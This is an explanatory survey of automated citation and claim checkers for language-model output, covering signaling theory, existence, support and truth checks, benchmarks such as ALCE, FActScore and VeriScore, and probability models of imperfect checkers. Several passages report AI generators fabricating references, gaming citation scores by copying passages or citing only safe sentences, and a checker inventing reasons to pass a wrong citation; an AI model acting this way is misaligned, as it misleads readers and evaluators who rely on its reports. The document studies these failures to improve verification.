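# Automated citation and claim checkers as a test of AI output

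## What a citation tells a reader and what a checker can test

A citation checker is a program that takes a statement and its source and returns a verdict on the citation. The simplest checkers look the source up in a catalogue of published works. More elaborate ones use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to compare the statement with the text of the source or to search for separate evidence. People want such tools mainly because language models also write fluent prose with references, some of which lead to no source or to a real paper about something else. Here, "generator" means the AI system that produced a statement and its citation, and "checker" means any automated tool that gives a verdict on them.

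### Why a citation used to be informative

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, list credit to earlier work, justification of a method and evidence for a claim among the reasons scholars cite. A reader deciding whether to believe a sentence needs the evidence. Even without opening the source, the reader can infer from the name and year in brackets that the writer probably found the work, read it and saw that it supports the sentence. This inference used to be reasonable because finding and reading a paper took effort, and because anyone who looked up a false citation could embarrass the writer.

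Economists would call such a citation a costly signal. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, developed the idea for employers, who can observe an applicant's education but not their ability. In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less able group 1 and the more able group ½. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and 1 to everyone else. Less able workers won't get *y\** units if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, and more able workers will if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. This works because education costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would get the same amount, and the employer couldn't use it to tell the groups apart.

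A signal that is easy to produce can still be reliable if misleading uses of it are punished. Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, contrasts the peacock's tail, which only a fit bird can grow, with the plumage badges that some sparrows use to advertise their fighting ability. Other sparrows harass or exclude a bird whose badge is misleading, which keeps the badges mostly honest. Citations were somewhat protected in both ways, because they took effort to produce and misleading ones could be punished. Marsili adds that a violation can hurt a reputation only if somebody detects it.

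When people trust a sign, those who lack the quality it indicates have a reason to copy it, which is called mimicry. A high-visibility vest will get a stranger onto many building sites, because vests are cheap and guards are busy. A sign can remain useful despite some mimicry, as long as most people who might fake it would lose more than they gain by doing so.

### Unread references before AI

People were copying citations from each other's reference lists long before language models existed. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated how common this is from misprints. If one author gets a digit wrong in a four-digit page number, the chance that another author independently makes the same error is about one in ten thousand, so a misprint that recurs many times must have been copied. Among 4,300 citations of a well-known physics paper, they found 196 with misprints, but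 only 45 distinct misprints, one of which appeared 78 times. If every distinct misprint came from someone who had consulted the original, and every repeat from someone who had not, the share of citers who consulted it was 45/196, or about 23%. The estimate is 22% if copiers can also introduce their own misprints, and 17% in a version of the model that starts from a correct first citation.

These numbers are rougher than they look. Someone may read a paper and still copy the reference from another paper's list, and in a later paper, *An introduction to the theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that they cannot rigorously rule this out. The estimate may therefore miss some readers. It may also count people who never read the paper, because their definition of a reader includes anyone who only checked the reference against a reliable database. Later authors have also overstated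 the result. Fang and colleagues write that 80% of authors did not read the full text of the papers they cited, but misprints cannot show whether someone read the full text.

Nonexistent papers can also enter the literature without AI. The publisher Elsevier made up an article, "The art of writing a scientific article", and a journal for it, to show authors how to format a reference. In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing describes how a researcher tried to find the article because one of its supposed authors had nearly the same name as a former colleague. By then, the made-up article had almost 400 citations in Web of Science, a large citation index, according to Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017).

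Citations of real papers were sometimes wrong too. Samsonau (2026), in *sciwrite-lint*, cites Mogull's 2017 review of 15 studies, which found a quotation error rate of 14.5%. In most of those cases, the source did not support the claim, contradicted it or was unrelated to it. In the literature those studies covered, a reader who took a citation at face value was therefore right about six times in seven, so a citation was imperfect but useful evidence that the source supported the claim.

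### When references became free to produce

A language model removes most of the effort of faking a reference. Without a search tool, it looks nothing up. *GhostCite* (2026) describes how the model combines real authors' names, plausible titles and prestigious venues that tend to go together, which can produce a perfectly formatted reference to a paper nobody wrote. Adding a search tool makes real sources more likely, but it does not ensure that the claim came from the source. *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* (2025) raises the possibility that models will write the text first and then add references by word association. Some human authors have always added references after writing, but they had to find something to cite.

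Abbonato (2026) argues in *CheckIfExist* that producing one more plausible citation now takes almost no effort, while readers, reviewers and editors still have to do the work of checking it. In Spence's account of signaling, a citation can then no longer distinguish authors who have read the source from those who have not, because both can produce it with nearly the same effort.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, extends the argument to whole papers. The work of producing a plausible paper used to act as a rough filter on unreliable research, and peer review came to depend on it. An author produces a paper once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to repeat the work of checking. Ma doubts that better models alone will fix this, since paper mills and careless authors can keep using worse ones. This is a position paper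 and doesn't measure the effect, but the incentive it describes is plausible.

Reviewers mostly do not check citations thoroughly, so exposure may not make up for the lost filter. Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 peer reviewers in AI and human–computer interaction, who treated citation checking as a low priority and verified only some citations. The researchers also examined the reviewer guidelines of six major conferences, and none explained how to judge whether a citation supports its claim. The workload has also grown. The average paper at CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, had about 15 references in the 1980s and more than 80 in 2024.

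The case for automated checkers is that examining every reference would make a bad one much more likely to be found, even though nobody can make references hard to write again. The strength of that case depends on what the checkers check. Abbonato's free tool takes seconds to find out whether a paper exists, so checking that is no longer much more work than writing the reference. Ma has in mind the slower work of tracing whether the evidence holds up.

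### Four questions about one citation

A five-sentence letter published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980 shows how much can be at stake in a single citation. Hershel Jick, a drug specialist at Boston University, and a graduate student reviewed the records of 39,946 hospital inpatients, roughly a third of whom had received narcotics. They found four documented addictions and concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients with no history of it. *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis* (Becker and Fiellin, 2017) reports that the letter had 608 citations by 2017, and that most of the citing authors used it as evidence that addiction is rare in patients who receive opioids. Suppose an author or a generator writes "Patients who take opioids at home for chronic pain rarely become addicted" and cites the letter.

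The cited letter exists, which anyone can confirm from a catalogue without reading it. Elsevier's made-up article would fail this check.

A checker can test whether a cited source contains what the citing author reports. Small errors are common, even among careful people. In a report on the misuse of the letter, CBS News described four addictions among nearly 40,000 patients "given powerful pain drugs". But 39,946 was the number of inpatients in the records, and only about a third of them had received the drugs, so the report makes addiction look about three times rarer than the letter does. One citing author quoted in the same report went further, changing "rare" to "literally at no risk for addiction".

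An author can report Jick's letter word for word and still cite it for a statement it doesn't support. Jick's patients received opioids in hospital for a short time, and Jick told reporters that the letter has no bearing on long-term use at home. Fang and colleagues describe an analysis in which fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned the hospital setting.

Finally, a citation can be faithful to a source that is wrong. If the author narrows the sentence to hospital patients with no history of addiction, the citation becomes faithful, but the evidence may still be poor. David Juurlink, who led the 2017 analysis of the letter's citations, told reporters that hospital databases were very limited in 1980. They could have missed some addictions, including any that doctors discovered after the patients went home.

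### Three checks and two kinds of error

Automated tools carry out three kinds of check, which correspond only loosely to these four questions.

An existence check tests whether the cited work or page exists as described. References to real works can contain errors, and this was common well before language models. Abbonato cites studies in which 25% to 54% of references contained at least one inaccuracy. A useful checker therefore has to distinguish a wrong page number from a fabricated reference, which cites a work that does not exist.

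A support check, which some papers call attribution checking, tests whether the cited source backs the statement, which depends on both what the source contains and whether that is enough. A citation to a real work that does not support the statement is a misattribution. Samsonau also treats content and support as a single question, which is convenient, but the two can differ a lot in difficulty. A checker can catch the CBS slip by comparing two passages. To reject the sentence about patients at home, it must also recognise that a hospital ward and a medicine cabinet are different settings for this purpose.

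A truth check, or fact verification, tests the statement against evidence that the checker retrieves itself, regardless of which source the author cited. It comes closest to testing whether the source is right, but only indirectly, because it evaluates the statement rather than the source. Some tools, including Samsonau's, also check for retractions. That would help little with the 1980 letter, because the journal added a warning note to it rather than retracting it.

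The three checks can disagree without any of them being wrong. These are the verdicts that a checker free of errors ought to return:

| Statement and citation | Existence check | Support check | Truth check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Patients who take opioids at home for chronic pain rarely become addicted", citing the 1980 letter | Pass | Reject | Reject |
| "Opioids taken at home can lead to addiction", citing the 1980 letter | Pass | Reject | Pass |
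| "Opioids taken at home can lead to addiction", citing an invented paper | Reject | No source to compare | Pass |
| "Addiction is rare in hospital patients with no history of it", citing the 1980 letter | Pass | Pass | Depends on the evidence retrieved |

A tool that reports only "verified" does not show the reader which of these cases applies. A truth check alone would pass a true sentence that cites an invented paper, and the fabricated reference would stay in the text for the next author to copy.

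Real checkers also make mistakes. A false pass occurs when the checker accepts a bad citation or claim, and a false flag when it rejects a good one. These terms are clearer than the more familiar "false positive", which papers use in opposite senses. Samsonau uses it for good citations that the tool wrongly flags, while a paper that counts "supported" as the positive result would use it for bad citations that the tool accepts. A support check would produce a false pass if it only matched the words "addiction is rare" in the letter and in the sentence about patients at home. An existence check could produce a false flag if it searched a database with poor coverage of regional journals, and an honest author would then have to show that the source exists.

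Both kinds of error affect signal value, which is how much a citation, or a checker's pass, should raise a reader's confidence. It depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which good statements pass divided by the rate at which bad ones do. A checker that passed nearly everything would have very few false flags but would be almost useless. The first question about automated checkers is therefore whether they restore the signal value that citations have lost, and for which kinds of check.

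The other concerns shared errors, which are mistakes that a generator and a checker make on the same items more often than they would if their errors were independent. Language models learn from published text, which includes hundreds of papers that misuse the 1980 letter. A generator trained on those papers might well produce the sentence about patients at home, and a checker trained on the same papers might accept it for the same reason. If that happens often, a second model adds much less protection than its error rate suggests, and it adds the least where the published record is wrong. Experiments can test whether shared errors are common enough to defeat the checkers.

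## How the checking tools work

Most checkers do one of four things: look a reference up in a catalogue, score whether a passage implies a statement, ask a general-purpose language model for a verdict, or split a text into small claims and search for evidence on each. These designs compare a statement with different things, which affects how exposed they are to shared errors. In grounded checking, the model is given the source text when it judges a claim, while in ungrounded checking it relies on what it retained from its training data.

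### Looking up the reference

An existence check first splits the reference into fields, such as the title, authors, year and DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers register for an article). *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) does this with fixed rules and uses a language model only when the rules fail to recover the main fields.

The tool then searches one or more databases. CheckIfExist, Abbonato's free tool, starts with Crossref, which holds records of over 140 million works, and requests the three closest matches. If Crossref returns nothing, the tool tries Semantic Scholar. If the best match scores below 70 out of 100 or has a visible problem, the tool queries Semantic Scholar and a third database, OpenAlex, and compares the author lists. Searching several databases helps because each has gaps. Crossref may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications,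 while OpenAlex covers more but has records of uneven quality. A checker for legal documents could work the same way with a court database, searching by the volume and page number in the case citation.

Titles often differ slightly from the database record, so both tools measure how similar they are. They use the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. For two titles *a* and *b*:

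similarity = 1 − (Levenshtein distance between *a* and *b*) / (length of the longer title)

One wrong letter in a 50-character title gives a similarity of 0.98. CheckIfExist ignores capitals and punctuation so that trivial differences don't lower the score.

A generator may attach invented authors to a real title, so CheckIfExist compares authors as well as titles. When the title similarity is above 80% but the author similarity is below 90%, it subtracts half the percentage of missing authors from the title score. A reference with a perfect title and half of its authors right gets 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 75. The program subtracts another 20 points for an author mismatch and 10 to 20 for each author who appears to be invented.

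Details of how a checker works can produce false flags. In its published pseudocode, CheckIfExist queries all three databases and then treats any author missing from even one of them as suspect. If the program follows this rule literally, when OpenAlex has no record of a real paper, it will flag all of that paper's authors.

CITECHECK searches the same three databases, with a web search as a last resort, but it uses a language model to rate how well the citation agrees with the closest record, from 0 to 10. The researchers used a separate set of examples to choose two thresholds that convert the rating into a label: "exact", "minor" (a real paper with some wrong details) or "major" (no plausible match). A second model call reviews suspicious cases, such as a working link to a real paper under someone else's title.

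A reader needs to know whether the tool found the work, found a near match, or could not resolve the reference. CITECHECK's "major" label covers both invented papers and references for which the search found nothing similar enough. A real thesis or technical report that no database lists and the web search misses will get the same label as a fabricated reference. A person should check these cases before anyone accuses the author.

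### Getting hold of the text

A catalogue record is enough for an existence check, but a support check needs the text of the source, and software often can't get it. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had two AI agents search for 102 known articles on a weather pattern. One agent found 42 of them without a university library login and 82 with one, and the other found 15 and 79. One agent also initially found none of the American Meteorological Society's 11 articles, which anyone can read free after a year, because the society's website blocked its automated requests. Some older articles were also an obstacle because they exist online only as scanned images.

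These agents were searching for literature rather than checking citations, but a checker would face the same barriers. If it can get only the abstract, it can't determine whether a claim missing from the abstract is in the results section or not in the paper at all.

### Deciding whether a passage supports a statement

Once it has the source text, a checker needs a definition of support. Many use Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defined for human raters. Under AIS, a statement *s* is attributable to a passage *P* if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to *P*, *s*". The definition deliberately leaves out whether *P* is correct, because Rashkin and colleagues thought a separate measure should deal with the quality of the source.

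This test works only if the statement makes sense on its own. "He was 25 years old" doesn't identify the person, and "George Harrison was 25 years old" leaves out when. The rater first has to use the surrounding text to work out the full meaning, in this case that Harrison was 25 when the album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage that gives his birth date as February 1943 and the release date as November 1968 supports that statement, even though it doesn't contain the number 25.

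Support can therefore involve some arithmetic and background knowledge, and it isn't obvious how much to allow. In another example, a passage lists the running times of three films, and the statement gives the total for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. A rater has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all the times are for the cinema versions.

*Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) reduced the test to two questions: can the rater understand everything in the response, and does the source fully support all of it? A response counts as attributable if most raters answer yes to both. Raters are slow and expensive, so the paper also used AutoAIS, which replaces them with an entailment model. This kind of model predicts whether one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. AutoAIS uses the source as the premise and the response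 as the hypothesis, and gives a 1 or a 0. *RARR* (2022), one of the first projects to use AutoAIS, compared it with human raters and found some bias towards false passes.

### Scoring an answer with several citations

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced the ALCE benchmark in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. The benchmark uses an entailment model to calculate two scores for answers that may have many sentences, each of which may cite several sources.

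Citation recall is the share of sentences that have full support. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, imply it, and 0 otherwise.

Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute support. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant". A citation is irrelevant if its passage alone does not imply the sentence but the sentence's other cited passages together do.

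Suppose a generator writes a four-sentence answer with five citations, A to E:

| Sentence | Citations | What the entailment model finds | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A implies the sentence | 1 | A: 1 |
| 2 | B, C | B implies it alone; C does not | 1 | B: 1, C: 0 |
| 3 | D | D implies the sentence | 1 | D: 1 |
| 4 | E | E does not imply the sentence | 0 | E: 0 |

Three of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 3/4. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 3/5. Redundancy alone does not lose a citation points, because Gao and colleagues recognised that writers often cite several sources for an important claim. For example, C would score 1 if it also implied sentence 2 by itself.

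The scores handle partial support badly. If E confirmed half of sentence 4, it would get 0, the same as a passage about something else. C would also get 0 if it confirmed half of sentence 2, because B supports the whole sentence on its own. But if B and C each confirmed a different half, both would score 1, because removing either would leave the sentence without full support.

A generator can also get nearly perfect citation scores by copying a search result and citing it. Gao and colleagues therefore measure fluency and correctness as well, which removes most of the benefit of copying. Copying a whole passage usually lowers the fluency score because the passage is too long to look like a normal answer, while copying only its first two sentences usually leaves out much of what the question asked for.

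### Training a small checker

General entailment datasets are not ideal for training claim checkers because a sentence from a language model may contain several facts, and the evidence for one of them may be spread across a document. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes how to train a small model for such cases. Labelled examples of real errors are scarce, so the researchers used larger models to generate artificial examples in two ways.

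The first method starts with a claim that a person wrote:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic claims, which are short statements of a single fact.
2. For each atomic claim, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only in combination. For Harrison's age, these could be the birth date and the release date.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences in its own words without drawing the conclusions. This document supports the original claim.
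4. GPT-4 writes another version with one of the sentences left out. If a further check by GPT-4 confirms that the atomic claim no longer follows, the new document becomes an example of missing support.
5. A program merges different subsets of the atomic claims into new claims and pairs them with the documents. A document without Harrison's birth date fails to support a claim about his age, but it may still support a claim about his band.

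Because of the last step, the training data pairs the same claim with documents that support it and with nearly identical documents that do not. The model therefore can't learn to mark a claim as supported merely because the document covers the same subject.

The second method starts with real documents, which are more like the text the checker will process in use. GPT-4 writes a one-sentence summary of each third of a document. The program then removes one sentence at a time from that third and uses an entailment check to find which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. It also pairs each summary with the other two thirds of the document, which may support some of its facts indirectly. These pairs are difficult examples because the passage and the summary share a subject.

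The two methods produced about 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. The best resulting model has 770 million parameters, which is small for a language model, and roughly matches GPT-4's accuracy at 1/400 of the cost. Cost matters because checking a short biography fact by fact, with five documents for each fact, can take 130 to 205 comparisons. MiniCheck reduces the number by checking whole sentences.

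MiniCheck scores each sentence against each document, and by default a sentence passes if its score is above 0.5. A higher threshold would reduce false passes but increase false flags. If there are several documents, the highest score counts, so a single document has to support the whole sentence. A sentence that combines facts from two sources will fail unless the user joins the sources into one document first.

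MiniCheck always compares a sentence with a document, but it is not fully independent of other models. GPT-4 generated much of MiniCheck's training data and filtered the examples, so MiniCheck may have learned some of GPT-4's mistakes about what counts as support.

### Asking a language model for a verdict

*Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared training a smaller model with prompting a large one. Prompting requires no training data and is now a common way to build a support check. The prompt contains the statement, the source text and a rubric that defines support. The model returns a verdict, often with a short explanation.

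*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to reports by AI research agents. The program extracts each sentence with its citation, downloads the cited page and runs three pass-or-fail checks. The first, whether the link works, doesn't require a language model. For the other two, a model judges whether the page is about the same topic as the sentence and whether it supports the specific facts. The last check fails if the page contradicts the facts or doesn't mention them, or if the model is uncertain. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of these judgments by hand to align the model with their own reading.

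The verdict also depends on choices that have little to do with the model. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program assigns it to all the preceding sentences that have no citation of their own. This often matches how language models cite, but it produces false flags when the citation was meant only for the last sentence. For the topic question, the program cuts the page to 5,000 characters, so a relevant section further down a long page may never reach the model. A page behind a paywall counts as a broken link, even if the citation is good.

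The model may also fail to make the comparison that the rubric requires. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested GPT-5 on court citations with altered page numbers. In one, a court quotes an earlier decision as holding that "statements must be analyzed in context". The quotation is on page 364, but the researchers changed the citation to page 371, which discusses competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the altered citation. When it made such mistakes, it matched only the general topic, made up a reason why the page supported the statement, or failed to check for the quoted words. An ordinary text search would have caught this error, so it seems sensible to run simple checks of quotations before using a model.

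Yes-or-no verdicts have the same problem with partial support as ALCE. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that such verdicts also don't account for what else the generator could have cited. A science-fiction script might support a sentence about inertia, but a physics book would be a better source if the search had found one. A citation that supports only part of a sentence may still be useful if nothing better is available.

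CiteEval uses the user's question, the full response and all the retrieved passages, including those that the generator did not cite. It first identifies where each statement comes from: the retrieved passages, the user's question, earlier parts of the response or the model's own knowledge. Only statements from the retrieved passages get a rating, so a sentence that repeats the question doesn't lose points for having no citation. CiteEval then lists changes that would improve the citations, such as deleting a misleading source or adding a more credible one. Finally, it rates the citations for each statement from 1 to 5 and averages these ratings to score the response.

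Human annotators followed this procedure for 1,200 responses. They traced 87% of the statements to the retrieved passages, and 62% of their ratings were a 5. An automatic version uses language models to identify where each statement came from and rate the citations.

On this scale, a passage that confirmed half of sentence 4 in the ALCE example could get a middling rating instead of 0. But CiteEval doesn't rate statements that come entirely from the model's own knowledge. This is reasonable for a measure of citation quality, but an invented fact could go unchecked. CiteEval can also leave out every statement without a citation, on the grounds that users of commercial search engines see only the cited sources. A generator could raise its score on that version by citing only its safest sentences.

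### Splitting a text and searching for evidence

A truth check doesn't need the author's citations at all. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern for the current tools. They found that a sentence by ChatGPT contained 4.4 facts on average, and that 40% of sentences mixed facts that had support with facts that did not. FActScore therefore splits a response into atomic claims and calculates:

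score = (number of atomic claims that the knowledge source supports) / (number of atomic claims)

A generator's score is the average over its responses, excluding questions it declined to answer. This assumes that support is always clear-cut, that every claim matters equally and that the knowledge source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions. The score still depends on what Wikipedia leaves out. Their annotators rejected the claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934) because neither her page nor the film's mentions it.

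One group of researchers tried four ways of automating the verdict on a claim. The first retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether the claim is true or false. The second hides each word of the claim in turn and uses a collection of text to estimate how likely that word is. The third accepts a claim only if the first two both do. The fourth gives the language model the claim without any passages, so it relies only on what it learned in training.

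FActScore ignores citations, so its results can be used to test whether citations are informative. In responses by Perplexity, an AI search engine, 36.0% of supported sentences had a citation, compared with 37.6% of unsupported sentences. The likelihood ratio is 36.0/37.6, or about 0.96, so in this 2023 sample a citation was almost no help in judging whether Wikipedia supported the sentence.

FActScore's method of extracting claims suits biographies better than other kinds of text. For example, it leaves pronouns in place, and a search for "His notable film credits include *The Game*" won't find much. SAFE (2024) adds a step that replaces vague references and another that drops irrelevant claims, and it searches Google instead of Wikipedia. Song, Kim and Iyyer (*VERISCORE*, 2024) found that SAFE split sentences too finely. It produced four overlapping claims about a museum called Longwood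 House, from "Longwood House is a place" to one that it is among the best Napoleonic museums in the world. They also found that the step for dropping irrelevant claims removed some worth checking, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) repeats this second criticism.

How a program splits sentences into claims can change the score a lot. Suppose a response has one true sentence and one false one. If the program splits the true sentence into four claims and leaves the false one whole, the response scores 4/5, although half of its sentences are false. In the ALCE example, if sentence 4 were split into two claims and E supported one of them, recall would rise from 3/4 to 4/5 without any change to the answer.

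Splitting can also remove the context that makes a claim right or wrong. One example from Song and colleagues is the statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Breaking this into a fact about Johnson and a fact about misconduct would lose the connection between them, which is the actual claim. Similarly, a program that shortened "addiction is rare in hospital patients with no history of it" to "addiction is rare in hospital patients" would be checking a different statement.

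VeriScore, built by Song and colleagues, extracts only verifiable claims. Each claim describes one event or state, with the details of time and place that identify it. The program works through the text one sentence at a time, using up to three earlier sentences and one later sentence for context, and skips advice, opinions and fiction. It then searches Google for each claim and gives a language model the titles, links and short extracts of up to ten results. A claim passes only if the results support every part of it.

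VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" if the search results either contradict it or are inconclusive, so the label rarely means that the claim is false. When people checked 320 claims against the search results, they found support for 55% and a contradiction for only 2.8%. The remaining 42% were inconclusive, because the claim was too vague or the results didn't cover all of it.

VeriScore also changes how the results add up. FActScore rewards a generator for writing very little, since a response with five safe claims can score 100%. VeriScore uses a measure from SAFE called F1@K, which combines precision *P*, the share of claims with support, with recall *R*, the number of claims with support divided by a target *K* (and never more than 1):

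F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If *K* is 30, a response with 15 of its 20 claims supported gets *P* = 0.75, *R* = 0.5 and a score of 0.6. A response with five claims, all supported, scores only 0.29. Papers set *K* differently. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims per response. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, uses the median number of supported claims, which is normally lower. If that lowered *K* to 20, the first response would score 0.75 instead of 0.6.

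VeriScore is still in use with newer models, but recent systems try to make the process more efficient. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trains one model to extract and verify all the claims in a response together, using evidence that the program has already collected. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text, uses longer documents as evidence instead of short extracts, and skips some searches when the model is confident. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to group claims about the same person or thing and search once for each group. If the model is highly confident in every claim in a group, it gives its verdicts without searching. EAVer needs about three searches per response, while the earlier systems in the paper's comparison need between 16 and 107.

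The best size for a claim remains unsettled. *TriQua* (2026) tries to keep claims small without losing their qualifiers. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes earlier systems that learn to split text in whatever way suits a particular verifier, and reports that the best size depends on the verifier. Published factuality scores are therefore hard to compare unless the same pipeline produced them.

### When the verdict can come from memory

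The designs differ in how much room they leave for ungrounded checking:

| Design | Evidence it uses | Can memory decide the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence lookup | A database record | No, if a program compares the fields. A model that compares them has the record in view. |
| Entailment model | The cited passage | It cannot give a verdict without a passage, though associations from training may affect the score. |
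| Prompted judge | The source text in the prompt | Yes. The model may accept a familiar claim that the text does not support. |
| Decompose, retrieve and verify | Search results | Sometimes. FaStFact and EAVer skip searches when the model is confident, and one version of FActScore never searches. |

A rubric can include an instruction to use only the source, but nothing in the design forces a prompted judge to follow it. An incorrect pass also does not show why the judge erred. When GPT-5 accepted the casino page, it may have recognised a familiar legal rule or just compared the text carelessly.

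Skipping searches is more worrying because the tool then relies on the model's memory by design. This saves money on familiar claims, and many of these will be correct. But a model can also assign high confidence to a mistake that is widespread in its training data, such as the common misuse of the 1980 letter on addiction. Without searching or special training, every model that Zheng and colleagues tested passed more than two-thirds of the unsupported claims on one of their two benchmarks. Their training reduces such errors but does not eliminate them.

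### Support is not provenance

Even when a checker is right to pass a citation, the result does not show where the generator got the statement. The generator may have taken the fact from the cited passage, or recalled it and found a citation afterwards. Gao and colleagues built one system that does the second by design. A language model answers from memory, and a program then attaches the best-matching passage to each sentence. A support check passes the citation if that passage agrees with the sentence.

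A model that writes its answer and citations together may do something similar. Van Dort and Heuss (2026, *How Do LLMs Cite?*) studied this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document, and told it to cite the document only if it was relevant. They then copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured how much this changed its tendency to start a citation instead of ending the sentence. A score of 0 meant the copied values made no difference, and 1 meant they fully reproduced the behaviour of the run they came from.

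Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether the name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal state when it produced the answer was not among the most important influences. When van Dort and Heuss strengthened by 20% the parts of the model that promoted citing, they restored more than 90% of the missing citations almost without changing the answers. This suggests that whether a model cites a passage is separable from whether the statement came from that passage.

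The evidence comes from one small model and mostly from very simple questions. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they cannot rule out that answering and citing share some mechanisms. Their results on harder questions with several documents suggest that the two do overlap, since strengthening the same parts of the model improved the citations and also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%.

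Citations once suggested that the writer had read the source before making the claim. Passing a support check does not show this, though that may not matter to a reader who only wants to know whether the source backs the statement. A generator that starts with a claim and then looks for a passage that agrees with it may overlook sources that disagree, and a support check that compares the claim only with the cited passage will not find them.

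## Formal models of an imperfect checker

A checker that makes mistakes can still be informative, and basic probability is enough to calculate how informative. The result may change when the people or systems supplying statements can respond to the checker. In some models their response eliminates the benefit of checking, while in others even a weak checker keeps them honest.

### What a pass is worth

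It is easiest to work with odds, which are the probability that a statement is good divided by the probability that it is bad. A statement with a 70% chance of being good has odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. By Bayes' rule, an observation multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the observation if good / probability of it if bad)

If good and bad statements carry citations equally often, the ratio is 1, and seeing a citation shouldn't change anyone's confidence. Perplexity's answers in the FActScore sample, with a ratio of 0.96, were close to this. When the observation is a pass from a checker, the ratio is:

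signal value of a pass = (1 − false-flag rate) / false-pass rate

In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) uses this formula to work out how reliable a system becomes when a checker filters its answers. If the checker wrongly flags 10% of good statements and wrongly passes 10% of bad ones, a pass has a signal value of 0.9/0.1 = 9, which raises the chance that a statement is good from 70% to about 95%. Halving the false-flag rate raises the signal value to only 9.5, while halving the false-pass rate doubles it to 18.

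The probability that an accepted statement is good depends on the starting odds as well as the checker's signal value. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives an example in which a checker accepts 90% of correct conclusions and 1% of wrong ones. A pass multiplies the odds that a conclusion is correct by 90, but if only one conclusion in a hundred is correct to begin with, an accepted one has a 48% chance of being correct. The same arithmetic applies when a checker flags references as fabricated. If one reference in a hundred is fabricated, and the checker flags 90% of fabricated references and 1% of real ones, slightly more than half of the references it flags will be real.

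### The errors this generator makes

A false-pass rate is always specific to a particular set of bad statements. Developers often make a test set by altering good statements, for example by changing a number or swapping in an unrelated source. But readers need the rate for the mistakes made by the generator whose output they are reading.

Suppose a checker passes 10% of the random errors in its test set, as published, but 60% of the generator's own errors, because those tend to sound right. If it also wrongly flags 10% of correct claims, the signal value of a pass is 0.9/0.1 = 9 on the test set but only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 in use. A pass then raises a 70% chance that a claim is correct to 78%, not the 95% that the published rate implies.

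Some evidence suggests that the false-pass rate does depend on the generator. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 language models as both generators and checkers on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. As the generators became more capable, the checkers caught a much smaller share of their errors but passed only slightly more of their correct answers. A false-pass rate measured on one generator may therefore be too low for a more capable one. The checkers in this study had no source text, so the effect could be weaker when checkers have one.

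Adding checkers is an obvious remedy. Aksu shows that signal values multiply in the ideal case, where the checkers' errors are independent once we know whether the statement is good. Two checkers with a signal value of 9 would then have a combined value of 81. But adding checkers also produces more false flags. If a statement has to pass three independent checkers that each reject 10% of good statements, 27% of good statements will fail at least one. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) treats false flags as a separate burden because somebody has to review them.

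If a checker's errors are not independent, repeated checking can make the accepted answers less accurate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example of asking the same checker repeatedly and taking a majority vote. In the example, 40% of the answers are correct, and the checker always passes 90% of these and never passes the rest. Of the wrong answers, 60% pass each check with probability 0.75, and the other 40% with probability 0.05. On a single call, wrong answers pass 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 47% of the time, and 56% of the accepted answers are correct. With enough calls, the majority vote passes every wrong answer in the first group and rejects the others, so the false-pass rate rises to 60% and the share of accepted answers that are correct falls to 50%.

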